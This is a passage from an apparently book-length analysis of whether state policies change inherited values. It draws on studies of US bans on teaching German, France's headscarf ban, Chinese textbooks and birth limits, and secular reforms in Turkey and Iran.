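By 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. Many attended private, mostly church-run schools that taught partly in German, and cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis had bilingual public schools. Other Americans generally thought of them as patriotic and quick to assimilate until the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Mobs then attacked German-Americans, and 23 states banned foreign languages from elementary schools between 1917 and 1923, either as languages of instruction or as subjects.

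Elected legislatures passed these laws, and the Supreme Court struck them down for private schools in 1923, so they were not the work of a single ruler. They are still useful because children under a ban in one state can be compared with similar children across the border who were not. Fouka (2020) found in *Backlash* that the children under a ban were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their children distinctively German names, and less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War.

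Fouka (2016), an earlier draft of *Backlash*, describes the method in detail. Indiana and Ohio banned German by name in 1919, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky had no language law. Fouka started with about 31,000 American-born men and boys with German parents who lived in counties along these borders in 1920, and traced about 14,600 of them to the 1930 or 1940 census. She compared those young enough to be in school under the ban with older ones, then checked whether the same age groups differed by as much across the border.

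She measured how German a first name was by how much more often it occurred among people of German origin than among other Americans. The ban's effect was similar in size to the difference between naming a son Ted and naming him Adelbert. She measured volunteering with army enlistment records from 1940 to 1942. Among men too old to have been affected by the ban, volunteering rates in the two pairs of states differed by about 2 percentage points. Among those who had been of school age, the rate was 9.6 points lower in Indiana and Ohio. After adjustments, the draft paper's estimate of the ban's effect is about 7 points, compared with an overall volunteering rate of only 13 per cent among the younger men.

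That is a surprisingly large effect for a law in force for about four years, especially since many of these men had probably never attended a school that taught in German. The evidence on marriage is weaker. In the draft, the ban raised the chance of marrying another German-American by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only after Fouka adjusted for the number of possible German spouses in each state. Her first estimate, without this adjustment, showed a decrease. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, which summarizes a different version of the paper, gives an effect of only about 1 point.

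The backlash came mostly from the families the model predicts. It was weaker, or even reversed, among children with only one German parent. It was stronger in counties with fewer Germans, where parents could not count on neighbours to pass on the culture, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had promoted schooling in German. Fouka's (2023) slides on the same case, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, present church records on Sunday-school enrolment as direct evidence that parents made up for what the schools had dropped.

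Wartime hostility, which these children also faced, does not seem to explain the effect of the bans, since Fouka notes that campaigns against German were about equally fierce in states with and without them. In a separate study, *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (2019), Fouka found that German immigrants responded to the hostility by giving their children more American names and applying for citizenship more often. The bans seem to have had the opposite effect.

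Not every study finds a backlash. Warren reports that Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer examined English-only laws across the country and found almost no average effect on immigrant children's English, literacy, time in school or military service. Children of immigrants were learning English quickly with or without a law. So the bans Fouka studied probably slowed the assimilation already under way, without necessarily making children more German than their parents.

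The bans did achieve one of their aims, which was to reduce the teaching of German. Most church schools did not bring German back after the Supreme Court's decision, and the number of high-school students learning it never recovered. *Language loyalty in the German-American Church* (1987) concludes that the church schools failed to preserve the language, especially after 1918. Many of the men who were more likely to marry German-Americans and give their sons German-sounding names therefore lived in communities that were losing the language.

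### The headscarf in French schools

France provides a more recent case of a school rule that fell mainly on one minority. In 1994 the education minister told head teachers to ban conspicuous religious symbols, chiefly the Islamic headscarf, and in 2004 parliament made the ban law. Its declared purpose was to keep schools secular. For some girls the ban set schooling against the religion they had learned at home, though it did not forbid anyone to be a Muslim.

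Abdelgadir and Fouka's *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (2019) found that girls of Muslim origin who were at school under France's 2004 headscarf ban were less likely to finish secondary education. More of them dropped out from the age of 17, when they legally could. They identified more strongly with Islam, but also with France. Economic Research Forum's *France's headscarf ban* (2019) reports that the gap in secondary attainment between Muslim and non-Muslim girls more than doubled. Few girls had worn a headscarf to school before the ban, so it must have affected many who never did. Abdelgadir and Fouka think these girls felt their schools had become hostile to them.

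Maurin and Navarrete (2023), in *Behind the veil*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the 1994 instruction. They found that it coincided with better results for girls of Muslim origin and more mixed marriages. Montpetit (2026), in *Behind the Veil of Origin*, suggests that the two studies disagreed because both had mostly inferred religion from family origin, and many people from Muslim countries are not Muslims. Using surveys that asked about religion directly, he reproduced the positive result for people of African origin, but found that the 1994 instruction lowered the share of Muslim women who finished high school by about 18 per cent. The 2004 law had no clear further effect, probably because most schools had already complied.

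This is the better measure of who was affected, and it supports the finding that a ban harmed girls' education. Its evidence of a religious backlash is mixed. Montpetit finds more veiling in public and more friendships with other Muslims, but no sharp rise in religiosity. Parents also don't seem to have resisted as the model describes. The effect was no greater in families that worked harder to pass on their faith, and Muslim parents did not move their daughters to private schools, where the ban did not apply. Muslim women who had been at school under the ban reported more unfair treatment there, which seems to better explain why they left early.

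### New politics textbooks in China

China's government introduced a new senior high-school curriculum between 2004 and 2010, partly to shape pupils' political views. Provinces switched in different years, so pupils of the same age studied from old or new textbooks depending on where they lived. To use this difference in timing, Davide Cantoni, whose work on the German princes appeared earlier, and four colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They compared students from the same province who had started senior high school just before and just after it switched.

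The new textbooks changed opinions in the direction the government wanted. According to a summary of the results by Carvalho and colleagues, students who had used them regarded China as more democratic, trusted government officials more, and were more sceptical of unrestrained Western democracy and of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

This comparison isolates the effect of schooling better than the German one in some ways. Students on either side of the change were only about a year apart in age and had lived through the same events, so a war or an economic crisis cannot explain the difference. But all of them had grown up under the Communist Party, so the study measures only the effect of replacing one set of official textbooks with another, which is much less than the effect of official schooling as a whole.

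Peking University students are among the best performers in the university entrance examination, so they had probably learned the textbooks more thoroughly than most pupils. The study could therefore overstate the effect on an average teenager. It could also understate it, because able students may have more access to other points of view. Either way, the result is weak evidence about farmers' children who left school at fifteen, before they would have used the senior high-school textbooks.

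The students also may not have believed what they told the researchers. If everyone hid their doubts to the same extent, a comparison between the two groups would still be valid. But students who had studied the new textbooks might have known better which answers the government now preferred, so some of the measured change could be outward compliance.

### Why the results differ

Beliefs at home are the best-supported explanation, because their influence shows up within countries as well as between them. Nazi schooling had more effect in towns that had voted for anti-Semites and less in areas that had voted for the left. The American bans provoked a much stronger reaction among children with two German parents than among children with one. The Chinese study is less informative about home beliefs, but the textbooks it examined praised a system that most students had known all their lives,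 and probably few parents were teaching them to oppose it.

The policies also differed in whom they singled out. Nazi schools taught most pupils that they belonged to a superior race, and the people later surveyed were of German descent, the group these lessons flattered. The American laws implied to pupils that their parents' language was unfit for a classroom. This difference may explain the backlash among German-Americans, who had been assimilating without much trouble and, as Fouka points out, were culturally close to other Americans.

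Targeting a minority does not always cause a backlash. In the nineteenth century the French state used schools to teach French to people who spoke Breton, Basque or Provençal. A teacher in the Loire reported in 1864 that villagers jeered at anyone who tried to speak French, but the programme eventually succeeded even in remote regions. Fouka suggests that such policies work better when the goal is attainable, when people gain a lot from joining the majority, and when the state enforces the rules strictly. The first two conditions seem to have held for German-Americans, so on her account weak enforcement is the most likely reason the American policy failed. Parents could still send their children to Sunday school, and the courts overturned the law within a few years.

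Parents' freedom to respond may therefore matter as much as their feelings. German parents in the 1930s could not open a rival school, and the Hitler Youth took up much of their children's time outside school. But not all dictatorships close off these options. In the 1970s Indonesia's authoritarian government built tens of thousands of secular primary schools, many of them in strongly Muslim areas. Muslims responded by founding religious schools, particularly at secondary level. In research that Carvalho and colleagues describe, people in areas with more of the new state schools were later more devout, and Islamic parties did better there.

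These explanations overlap, and three main cases are too few to separate them. The American families held a different identity from the one the schools promoted, belonged to a targeted minority and were free to respond, while most German families differed in all three respects. The studies also measured different things, with the American results based on public acts, such as choosing a name or joining an army, and the German and Chinese results based on survey answers.

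The studies also measured effects at different times. Fouka observed marriages, names and enlistments about one to two decades after the bans, and the German surveys took place more than fifty years after Nazi schooling ended. Cantoni and his colleagues surveyed students within a few years after they left school, while the government that had written their textbooks was still in power. Researchers could match the German evidence only by surveying the same students in the 2060s, and only if the Communist Party had lost power long before then.

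## What survived Mao's death in China

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, but within about eight years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976 it had dropped most of his economic programme and part of his social programme. Deng Xiaoping and other leaders who made these changes had helped Mao impose those programmes. A ruling party can therefore abandon some of its founder's values even when no rival has displaced it.

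### What Mao imposed

The party began with land reform. From 1947 to 1953, officials gave each rural family a class label, such as landlord or poor peasant, and divided the landlords' fields among their neighbours. Historians' estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to more than two million. From 1955 the party pushed the peasants to pool their new fields in collective farms, and by the end of 1958 almost the whole rural population belonged to about 26,000 communes, whose officials decided what people grew. The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people, and perhaps more than 40 million.

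Children inherited their father's class label, and a bad one could keep them out of university, the army and the party. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the government closed secondary schools and universities. Bands of students called Red Guards attacked the "Four Olds" (old ideas, culture, customs and habits). Officials had put religion under state-run associations in the 1950s, and now almost every temple, mosque and church closed. Lineages, large groups of families descended from one male ancestor, had already lost the land that paid for their ceremonies, and Red Guards burned many of their genealogies.

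### What Deng's government undid and what it kept

Within a month of Mao's death, his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, who had helped lead the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, returned in 1977 and was the dominant leader by the end of 1978. Universities resumed entrance examinations in the winter of 1977. In January 1979 the party removed the class labels of most landlords and rich peasants and stopped treating their children as class enemies.

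Some farmers abandoned collective farming before the government did. In late 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's fields among themselves. The party's draft farm policy that December still forbade this. But harvests rose where local officials tolerated the practice, and the leadership approved it nationally in 1982. By the end of 1983, more than nine in ten farming households were working their own plots.

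In 1982 the party allowed public worship again in five recognised religions, although its own members still had to be atheists. Villagers rebuilt temples and ancestral halls, especially in the south-east, and compiled new genealogies, sometimes from copies that relatives had hidden.

Deng firmly protected the party's own power. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981), whose drafting he supervised, reaffirmed four principles: the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, the party's leadership, and Marxism–Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought. In the passage on Mao, which China Daily's *Comrade Mao Zedong's Historical Role and Mao Zedong Thought* (2007) reprints, the committee admitted that he had made "gross mistakes" in the Cultural Revolution but ruled that "his merits are primary and his errors secondary".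 Deng explained in *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981) that discrediting Mao would discredit the party and the state.

That verdict let the party reject Mao's policies without disowning its founder, and it has lasted. In a new resolution on its history in 2021, under Xi Jinping, the party again rejected the Cultural Revolution and held Mao responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was a catastrophe and Mao was responsible*. Village collectives also still own China's farmland, and households have only the right to use it. The sequence fits Caplan's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in Communist China, although the new leaders kept everything their own authority rested on.

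### The grandchildren of the old elite

Mao's government had also tried to stop well-off families from passing on their advantages and outlook. Alesina, Seror and colleagues followed three generations to see whether it succeeded (*Persistence through Revolutions*, 2020). They digitised county gazetteers, local chronicles that record how land was distributed before and after the reform. They took incomes and attitudes from a large household survey, and used the class labels of respondents' grandparents to identify the old elite, roughly the richest tenth of the population. The grandparents were born before 1940 and the children between about 1940 and 1965. The grandchildren were born after that, so they reached their teens as the Cultural Revolution was ending or later.

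In the short run the levelling worked. Landlords had owned more than six times as much land as other people, and after the reform they owned no more than poor peasants. The Gini coefficient for land within counties, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.5 to below 0.1. The landlords' children got no more schooling than other children, and if anything less. They were also more likely to go hungry in the famine and much less likely to join the party.

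The grandchildren, however, earn about 17 per cent more than people from other families and have over 10 per cent more years of schooling. They work longer hours, mind inequality less, are more individualistic and pro-market, and are more likely to think that hard work brings success. One landlord's grandson, Huang Guangyu, collected rubbish for a living as a child. He later founded the electronics retailer GOME and became the richest man in mainland China.

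This recovery was modest. Alesina and colleagues calculate that a grandchild of the old elite had a 13.4 per cent chance of being in the top tenth by income, compared with an estimated 14.1 per cent over three generations in the United States and 11.1 per cent in Canada. If ancestry made no difference, the chance would be 10 per cent. The revolution also had a lasting effect on local inequality. The counties where land had been most unequal before the reform were among the most equal in housing wealth in 2000.

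The best evidence that parents passed on these attitudes comes from differences within the old elite. The attitudes are much stronger among grandchildren who live with their parents, and absent among those whose parents died early. The first comparison could mislead because children choose whether to live with their parents, but the second largely avoids this problem because few children have any control over when their parents die. Alesina and colleagues say they cannot test a genetic explanation directly, but the second comparison counts somewhat against it, since children whose parents died early still inherited their genes. Hidden family wealth is an unlikely cause, since private assets were illegal until the 1980s and most of these families were rural.

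It is harder to say how much the attitudes contributed to the higher incomes. The income gap largely disappears once the researchers control for education and attitudes, but earning more may itself make people mind inequality less. The survey also misses the families of landlords who were killed before they had children or who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong.

The middle generation worked longer hours than their neighbours but did not express a stronger belief in effort. They may have learned to keep quiet about their values while still showing them to their children. Mao's government had taken these families' land, schools and reputation, but had mostly left parents and children living together.

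### How the state limited births

With birth control, by contrast, the state has reversed its policy, but people have not gone back to their old behaviour. Mao originally opposed birth control. When the economist Ma Yinchu, president of Peking University, called for contraception and late marriage in 1957, the party campaigned against him, and he had to resign in 1960. According to *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026), Mao had changed his mind by the early 1970s, and in 1973 the government introduced the "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign. Couples were to marry in their mid-twenties, wait at least three years between births and stop at two children. The campaign was officially voluntary, but birth-planning workers in villages and workplaces put heavy pressure on couples.

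China's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from about six in 1970 to under three in 1978. Most of the decline therefore came before the one-child policy. Guo, Yi and Zhang report two estimates of how much the government's campaign to reduce births contributed to the fall in the 1970s. One uses the different dates at which provinces set up bodies to enforce the campaign, and attributes about half of the fall to it. The other attributes around 30 per cent, or 0.95 births per woman.

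Deng's government kept this part of Mao's late programme and made it harsher. Leaders worried that the many children born in the 1960s would soon have children themselves, and the missile scientist Song Jian used computer projections to persuade them that only a one-child limit would be enough. The party announced the limit nationally in September 1980. Officials enforced it with fines, dismissals, sterilisations and forced abortions. Rural resistance led the government in 1984 to let some village couples have a second child, in many provinces only if the first was a girl. In 1991 it tightened control again by tying local officials' promotion to birth targets, and fertility soon fell below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population stable.

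Even then, the one-child policy caused only part of the fall in fertility. *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, from SCCEI, a China research centre at Stanford, summarises a study of nearly four million women that compared the Han majority with ethnic minorities, who were largely exempt from the policy. It attributes 38 per cent of the decline to the policy. The true share may be higher, because if minorities copied their Han neighbours in having fewer children, the comparison would understate the policy's effect. Guo, Yi and Zhang describe evidence of such copying during the 1970s campaign.

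### Births since the limit ended

The government relaxed the one-child rule for some couples from 2013, allowed everyone two children from January 2016 and raised the limit to three in 2021. Fertility rose only briefly, to 1.80 children per woman in 2017, as older couples had the second child they had been waiting to have. According to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, the fewest since records began in the 1950s. Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern-era low in 2025* (2026) reports a birth rate of 5.63 per 1,000 people in 2025 and a total fertility rate of 1.1 in 2024.

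In 2025 the state began paying a national childcare subsidy and made the last year of preschool free. Ford (2026), in *China*, reports that financial incentives have not had the desired effect. That is a fair judgement of earlier local schemes, but it is too soon to judge the national subsidy, because the government announced it in July 2025, after nearly all of that year's babies had been conceived.

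### Did the small-family norm outlive the rule?

Low birth rates after the limit ended do not show that the state created a lasting preference for small families. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference in *The Intergenerational Impact of Birth-Control Policies on Fertility* by studying daughters whose mothers had lived under the policy for different lengths of time. Most provinces adopted the one-child rule between 1979 and 1982. The younger a girl was when her province adopted it, the less time her mother had had to have more children before then.

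The study used the 2020 census records of 75,438 urban Han women born between 1969 and 1980. After adjusting for province and year of birth, it found that women born a year after the rule began had 0.22 fewer children than women who were five at the time. The corresponding reduction for their mothers was 0.33. The daughters did not differ detectably in education, employment or whether they lived with their parents, so these factors are less likely to explain why they had fewer children.

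Surveys of how many children people would want without any restrictions suggest how the norm arose. In 1987, mothers who had been more exposed to the rule still wanted as many children as other mothers did, but their daughters and teenage grandchildren want fewer. The mothers may have complied without changing their preferences, while their children came to sincerely prefer small families because they grew up in them and saw them as normal.

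The estimate of 0.22 is probably too high. The effect comes almost entirely from births after the policy was relaxed, yet the average number of children among women in these age groups rose by only 0.09, from 1.37 in 2013 to 1.46 in 2020. The youngest women, who were the most exposed, accounted for more than their share of that rise, but 0.22 is still large by comparison. The estimate is also only marginally significant. Yin's *Intergenerational transmission of fertility* finds a much smaller link, with couples having only 0.034 to 0.068 more children if husband and wife each have one more sibling. That figure may understate the link with preferences, because the policy was still restricting couples' choices.

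Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025), in *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, compared city-dwellers born just before and just after the start of 1980. The share who were only children rose from 27 to 42 per cent, and the average ideal number of children fell from 1.72 to 1.62. Dividing the second change by the first implies that being an only child because of the policy lowers a person's ideal by about 0.6 children. IZA's *The long shadow of China's one-child policy* describes a study of Chinese women who had moved to the United States, where no policy limited family size. Those who had spent longer under the one-child policy had fewer children, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the family each woman grew up in. Emigrants are not typical, but the study shows that the effect can persist outside China.

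When China moved to a two-child policy, the average number of children people described as ideal rose by about 0.2, according to an LSE summary of related research. Some people had apparently been giving the approved answer, or had stopped considering a second child because they were not allowed to have one.

Comparing China with South Korea and Taiwan helps show how much the one-child policy explains today's births. Both governments promoted contraception from the 1960s, but neither legally limited the number of children. Fertility in each fell from about six children per woman to under three in roughly fifteen years, about twice as long as China took, and dropped below 2.1 in the mid-1980s, several years before China's did. In 2024 it was about 0.75 in South Korea and just under 0.9 in Taiwan, lower than in China. An East Asian society can therefore reach China's present birth rate, or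 a lower one, without a one-child policy.

Common explanations for low birth rates in all three places are the costs of housing and education, long working hours and the unequal division of childcare. Marriage matters too, because few unmarried women in any of them have children. CommBank's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (2026) reports that Chinese marriages fell from 7.68 million in 2023 to about 6.1 million in 2024. High house prices alone don't explain the latest fall in births well, since Chinese house prices have dropped since 2021 and births have kept falling. China also has fewer women of childbearing age, partly because the state tightly restricted births in the 1990s.

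Chen and Gietel-Basten note that the average ideal family size in urban China is below two children, while in most other countries with low fertility it is still two or more. This low ideal cannot fully explain China's low fertility. In a 2022 survey of 13,479 people in central China, *Fertility intentions to have a second or third child* found an average ideal of 1.85 children, well above the national fertility rate. Only 29.7 per cent of those with one child intended to have another.

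The imposed norm thus seems to be real and have outlasted the rule, but it is probably a secondary cause of the present birth rate. Without it, China's fertility would very likely still be low today, though perhaps not quite this low, and would have fallen later.

### Why some changes were easier to reverse

Collective farming needed constant enforcement because most farmers did better without it. Farmers in their late forties or older in 1978 had worked family land as adults, so they knew how to farm that way once officials stopped preventing it. The class labels were an official classification that the party could cancel without threatening anyone in power. Party rule lasted because the people who could have ended it by decree benefited from it.

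Small families can persist without enforcement because having only one child saves a couple money and time, and the longer most couples do this, the more normal it looks. Officials can prevent a birth with a fine or an operation, but to raise the birth rate they must get millions of couples to take on about twenty years of expense.

Force can raise births for a time. Romania's Communist government banned most abortions in 1966, and the fertility rate almost doubled the next year, but it fell back over the following years as people found ways around the law. China has tried nothing so severe, so its experience since 2016 shows only that allowing couples to have more children and offering them modest payments have not been enough to raise births.

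## Secular and Islamic rule by decree in Turkey and Iran

In Turkey and Iran, the reformers' opponents chose which reforms to drop, whereas in China the party that had carried out Mao's programme made that choice. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's president from 1923 to 1938, and Reza Shah Pahlavi, who ruled Iran from 1925 to 1941, both tried to push Islam out of law, schools and dress. Turkish voters have since elected several governments more religious than Atatürk's, yet most of his laws are still in force. Reza Shah's best-known reform, a ban on the veil, lapsed when foreign armies forced him out, and after the 1979 revolution Iran's new rulers made the veil compulsory.

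### What Atatürk imposed

Atatürk had led the resistance to the European armies that tried to divide Turkey after the First World War, so he began his rule with a war hero's prestige. In March 1924 parliament abolished the caliphate, the office through which Ottoman sultans had claimed to lead the world's Muslims. It also put every school under the education ministry, and mosques and clergy under a state Directorate of Religious Affairs, the Diyanet. The religious courts closed a month later. In 1925 the government shut the lodges of the Sufi brotherhoods and made men replace the fez with a European hat.

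The largest legal change came in 1926, when Turkey replaced Islamic family law with a translation of the Swiss civil code. The new code banned polygamy, recognised only civil marriages, and gave daughters the same inheritance as sons. In 1928 parliament removed Islam from the constitution as the state religion and replaced the Arabic script with Latin letters. From 1932 the call to prayer had to be in Turkish. In 1934 parliament required everyone to have a surname and gave women the vote in national elections. That year the cabinet also turned Hagia Sophia, Istanbul's most famous mosque, into a museum.

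Special courts had people hanged for protesting against the hat law, and the army put down a large Kurdish and religious revolt in 1925. But Atatürk never banned the veil nationally. He discouraged it in speeches, and some town councils banned the face veil in the 1930s.

Islamic family law in Turkey ended "almost overnight", as The American Interest's *Secular Sort Of* (2013) says of the caliphate and Islamic law as a whole, but Ottoman governments had spent nearly a century preparing the way for the change. The Century Foundation's *Turkey's Troubled Experiment* traces the process to a reform edict of 1839, after which the empire imported European laws and institutions and began to give its subjects equal citizenship. By 1926 Turkey already had judges and lawyers used to applying laws written by the state.

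### How far the new identity spread

Atatürk promoted the new order in person, visiting more than 150 cities, about a quarter of the total, between 1923 and 1938. Assouad (2021), in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, used newborns' names to measure whether these visits had any effect. Official linguists had invented or revived "Pure Turkish" words to replace Arabic and Persian ones. Turkish first names are usually ordinary nouns, so she could identify the new words among the names on all the country's birth certificates from 1920 to 1950. She compared how the use of these names changed in districts after a visit with how it changed in districts Atatürk had not visited. Because he might have chosen places that already supported him, she repeated the analysis using only districts he passed through on the way to somewhere else.

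A visit from Atatürk raised the share of babies with Pure Turkish names by an average of 0.45 percentage points, or 7 per cent of the earlier level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and disappeared after about twenty-five. Other districts may have caught up, so this does not necessarily mean that parents rejected the new identity. The birth records end in 1950, so they cover the twenty-five years after a visit only for places he visited by about 1925.

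The visits seem to have worked mainly through local organisations. Atatürk's party was more likely to open a cultural centre (a People's House) in a place he had visited, and these centres also raised the share of Pure Turkish names. The visits had the strongest effect where he met local notables and a weak effect where he met only crowds. Assouad concludes, as many historians have, that the reforms succeeded mostly among an educated elite, and that this was enough to keep the regime in power. She accepts that a name could reflect conviction, opportunism or fear.

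### The army, the courts and the voters

Atatürk's party continued to rule alone after his death in 1938, but allowed real competition after the Second World War and lost the election of May 1950 to the more conservative Democrat Party. About a month later, the new parliament lifted the ban on the Arabic call to prayer. Mosques could still use Turkish, but almost none did. Eighteen years of enforcement had apparently produced only outward compliance. The Democrats kept Atatürk's civil code and alphabet.

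Over the next half-century the army overthrew or forced out governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997, each time presenting itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic. The courts were its main civilian partner. *Preaching to the Future* (Benzer and Tukiainen 2025) describes how judges shut down several small Islamist parties in the 1950s. The engineer Necmettin Erbakan founded the National Order Party in 1970, and it lasted until the coup of 1971. Erbakan had a new party within about a year, and it won 11.8 per cent of the vote in 1973.

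Yildirim (2024) calls this secularisation brutal and militant, and sees the later election victories of religious parties as a populist response to it. The guardians were less consistent than that suggests. The Radical Philosophy essay *Thinking critically with Saba Mahmood* points out that the generals who took power in 1980 added Islamic values of obedience and sacrifice to the school curriculum because they feared communism. They kept the headscarf ban, but their 1982 constitution made religion lessons compulsory.

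### Religious schools

State schools also gave political Islam some of its first activists. Imam-Hatip schools train prayer leaders and preachers. Atatürk's government had let them close by 1930, but the state reopened them in 1951 and built many more in the 1970s. Benzer and Tukiainen compared election results from 1969 to 1995 in towns that did and did not get one of these schools. A school raised the vote for Islamist parties by 1.93 percentage points, about 17 per cent of their average share. This accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise in the Islamist vote in those towns between 1973 and 1995, the year Erbakan's Welfare Party came first nationally.

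The schools probably changed votes partly through youth organisations rather than through lessons alone. A new school made a town about 25 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the main Islamist student union, and Benzer and Tukiainen estimate that such organisations account for about half of the effect on votes. Branches that held ideological discussion groups had the largest effect, while those that offered sport or cultural events had no measurable effect. Men who reached secondary-school age after the expansion were also more religious in later surveys, but women were not, which fits this explanation because the youth organisations admitted only men. The towns that received schools may have been changing in other ways, though the result held when the researchers matched them with similar towns.

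The army tried to reverse this in 1997. It forced out Erbakan's government, and parliament raised compulsory secular schooling from five years to eight, which closed the lower grades of the Imam-Hatip schools. Their enrolment fell from about half a million to around 65,000 in six years. *Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote* (Cesur and Mocan, 2013) used a 2012 survey to compare people young enough to be affected by the law with people slightly too old. The additional schooling made women less likely to call themselves religious, cover their heads or vote for Islamic parties, but it had no clear effect on men.

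Secular schooling therefore changed some people's beliefs, but the law that provided it angered many religious families. The Center for American Progress's *Re-Educating Turkey* (2015) reports that the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which has governed since 2002, regards the expansion of Imam-Hatip schools as righting a historical wrong. The party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has said he wants to raise a "pious generation". In 2012 his government reopened the schools' lower grades, and within a few years more than a million pupils attended.

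The headscarf ban followed a similar course. After the 1980 coup, the authorities banned headscarves at universities, so the ban applied to adults, unlike the French ban for schoolchildren. Universities enforced it strictly after 1997. When the AKP amended the constitution to lift the ban in 2008, the Constitutional Court annulled the amendment and came within one vote of closing the party. Over the next few years, the AKP won control of the courts and the army. Universities stopped enforcing the ban from 2010, and the government let most civil servants cover their hair in 2013 and army officers in 2017.

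### Which reforms still stand

The AKP has mostly undone measures that generals and judges introduced after 1980. It has changed less of what Atatürk himself did.

| Measure | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of the caliphate | 1924 | Stands |
| Single school system under the state | 1924 | Stands, but includes many religious schools |
| Closure of Sufi lodges | 1925 | Still law, though brotherhoods operate fairly openly |
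| European hats | 1925 | Still law, but nobody enforces it |
| Civil code on the Swiss model | 1926 | Stands, in a revised version from 2002 |
| Latin alphabet | 1928 | Stands |
| Call to prayer in Turkish | 1932 | Reversed in 1950 |
| Surnames and women's vote in national elections | 1934 | Stand |
| Hagia Sophia as a museum | 1934 | Reversed in 2020 |

Atatürk's religious directorate also survives, more than eighty years after his death, but it now works against what he wanted. He used it to keep Islam under control, and Erdoğan's government uses it to promote Islam. *Sovereign Islam in Türkiye* (2026) argues that both men used religion to consolidate their power, though in different ways. The Berkley Center's *Repressive Religious Political Strategy and Everyday Politics in Turkey* observes that Turkey could still count as secular on its own terms if Turkish secularism means that the state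 governs Islam.

Erdoğan has had trouble changing private belief too. Çokgezen's *Can the State Make you More Religious?* compares World Values Survey results from before and after the AKP's first sixteen years in power and finds that belief in God, mosque attendance and trust in the clergy all fell. The Berkley Center reports that the polling company Konda found the share of self-described atheists rose from 1 to 3 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The Center attributes the rise to a backlash among young people against the government's use of religion.

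These figures cannot prove a backlash, because religion might have declined faster without the AKP. A rival explanation is that each generation is slightly less religious than the one before, but *Religious Rebound, Political Backlash, and the Youngest Cohort* found minimal evidence of this pattern in several decades of Turkish surveys. Religiosity in Turkey seems to depend at least partly on the politics of the moment, as Catholic voting did in Germany.

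### Reza Shah and the veil

Reza Shah was an army officer who seized power in 1921 and made himself king four years later. He had already introduced state courts and schools and a dress code for men when he visited Turkey in 1934 and admired what he saw. In 1935 he changed the dress code to require European hats. When crowds gathered at a shrine in Mashhad that July to protest, troops opened fire. Estimates of the dead range from dozens to well over a thousand.

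In January 1936 Reza Shah of Iran announced that women should stop wearing the veil. He appeared at a public ceremony with his wife and daughters, who wore European hats, and officials had to bring their wives to receptions unveiled. The police stopped women in the street and pulled off their chadors, the long cloaks that cover the hair and body. Shops, buses and public baths had to turn away veiled women. Some women welcomed the change and enrolled at the new university, but others hardly left home for years, and some families took their daughters out of school.

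The ban lasted less than six years. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941 to secure a supply route, and Reza Shah abdicated in September. His son Mohammad Reza Shah inherited the throne, the ministries and the police, but the police stopped enforcing the ban and many women immediately covered themselves again. The new king was weak and wanted the clergy's support, and nobody else in authority cared enough about the ban to keep enforcing it despite public anger.

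Many educated, urban women remained unveiled by choice. By the 1970s uncovered hair was common in the middle-class districts of Tehran, while most women in villages, small towns and poorer districts covered theirs. The policy may have sped up unveiling among women already inclined to it, but Iran has no survey from before 1936 to show by how much.

### Did secularisation cause the revolution?

There is some evidence that the revolution of 1978 and 1979, which brought the cleric Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini to power, was a revolt against secular rule. Khomeini first became nationally known in 1963 by opposing the Shah's reforms, which included votes for women. A 1967 law limited polygamy and men's right to divorce without going to court, and in 1976 the Shah replaced the Islamic calendar with one that began with the ancient Persian kings. The clergy had lost courts, schools and income to the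 state over fifty years.

The timing fits less well, because the most coercive secularisation had ended in 1941, 37 years before the protests began. In August 1978 the government restored the Islamic calendar and closed the casinos to placate religious opinion, but the demonstrations grew. This suggests that the crowds had other grievances, although the concessions may also have made the government look weak.

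Economic explanations of the revolution start with the oil boom of 1973 and 1974. The Shah spent the money so quickly that prices and rents soared, and he blamed merchants. From 1975 his government fined or jailed thousands of shopkeepers for overcharging, which turned the bazaar merchants against him. It cut spending in 1977, and many building workers lost their jobs. But Iranians were still far better off than in 1963, and many countries have had worse slumps without a revolution.

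The political explanation is that the Shah left people no legal means of opposing him. Many Iranians had regarded him as a foreign client since 1953, when a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the elected prime minister. His secret police broke up the liberal and left-wing parties, and in 1975 he made Iran a one-party state. Mosques were among the few places where opponents could still meet. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in 1982 that oil income had freed the state from depending on any social class, so none had a reason to defend it, and that the mosques and bazaars gave its opponents an organisation. Once the protests looked likely to succeed, people who had hidden their views joined in, as in Kuran's model of Eastern Europe in 1989.

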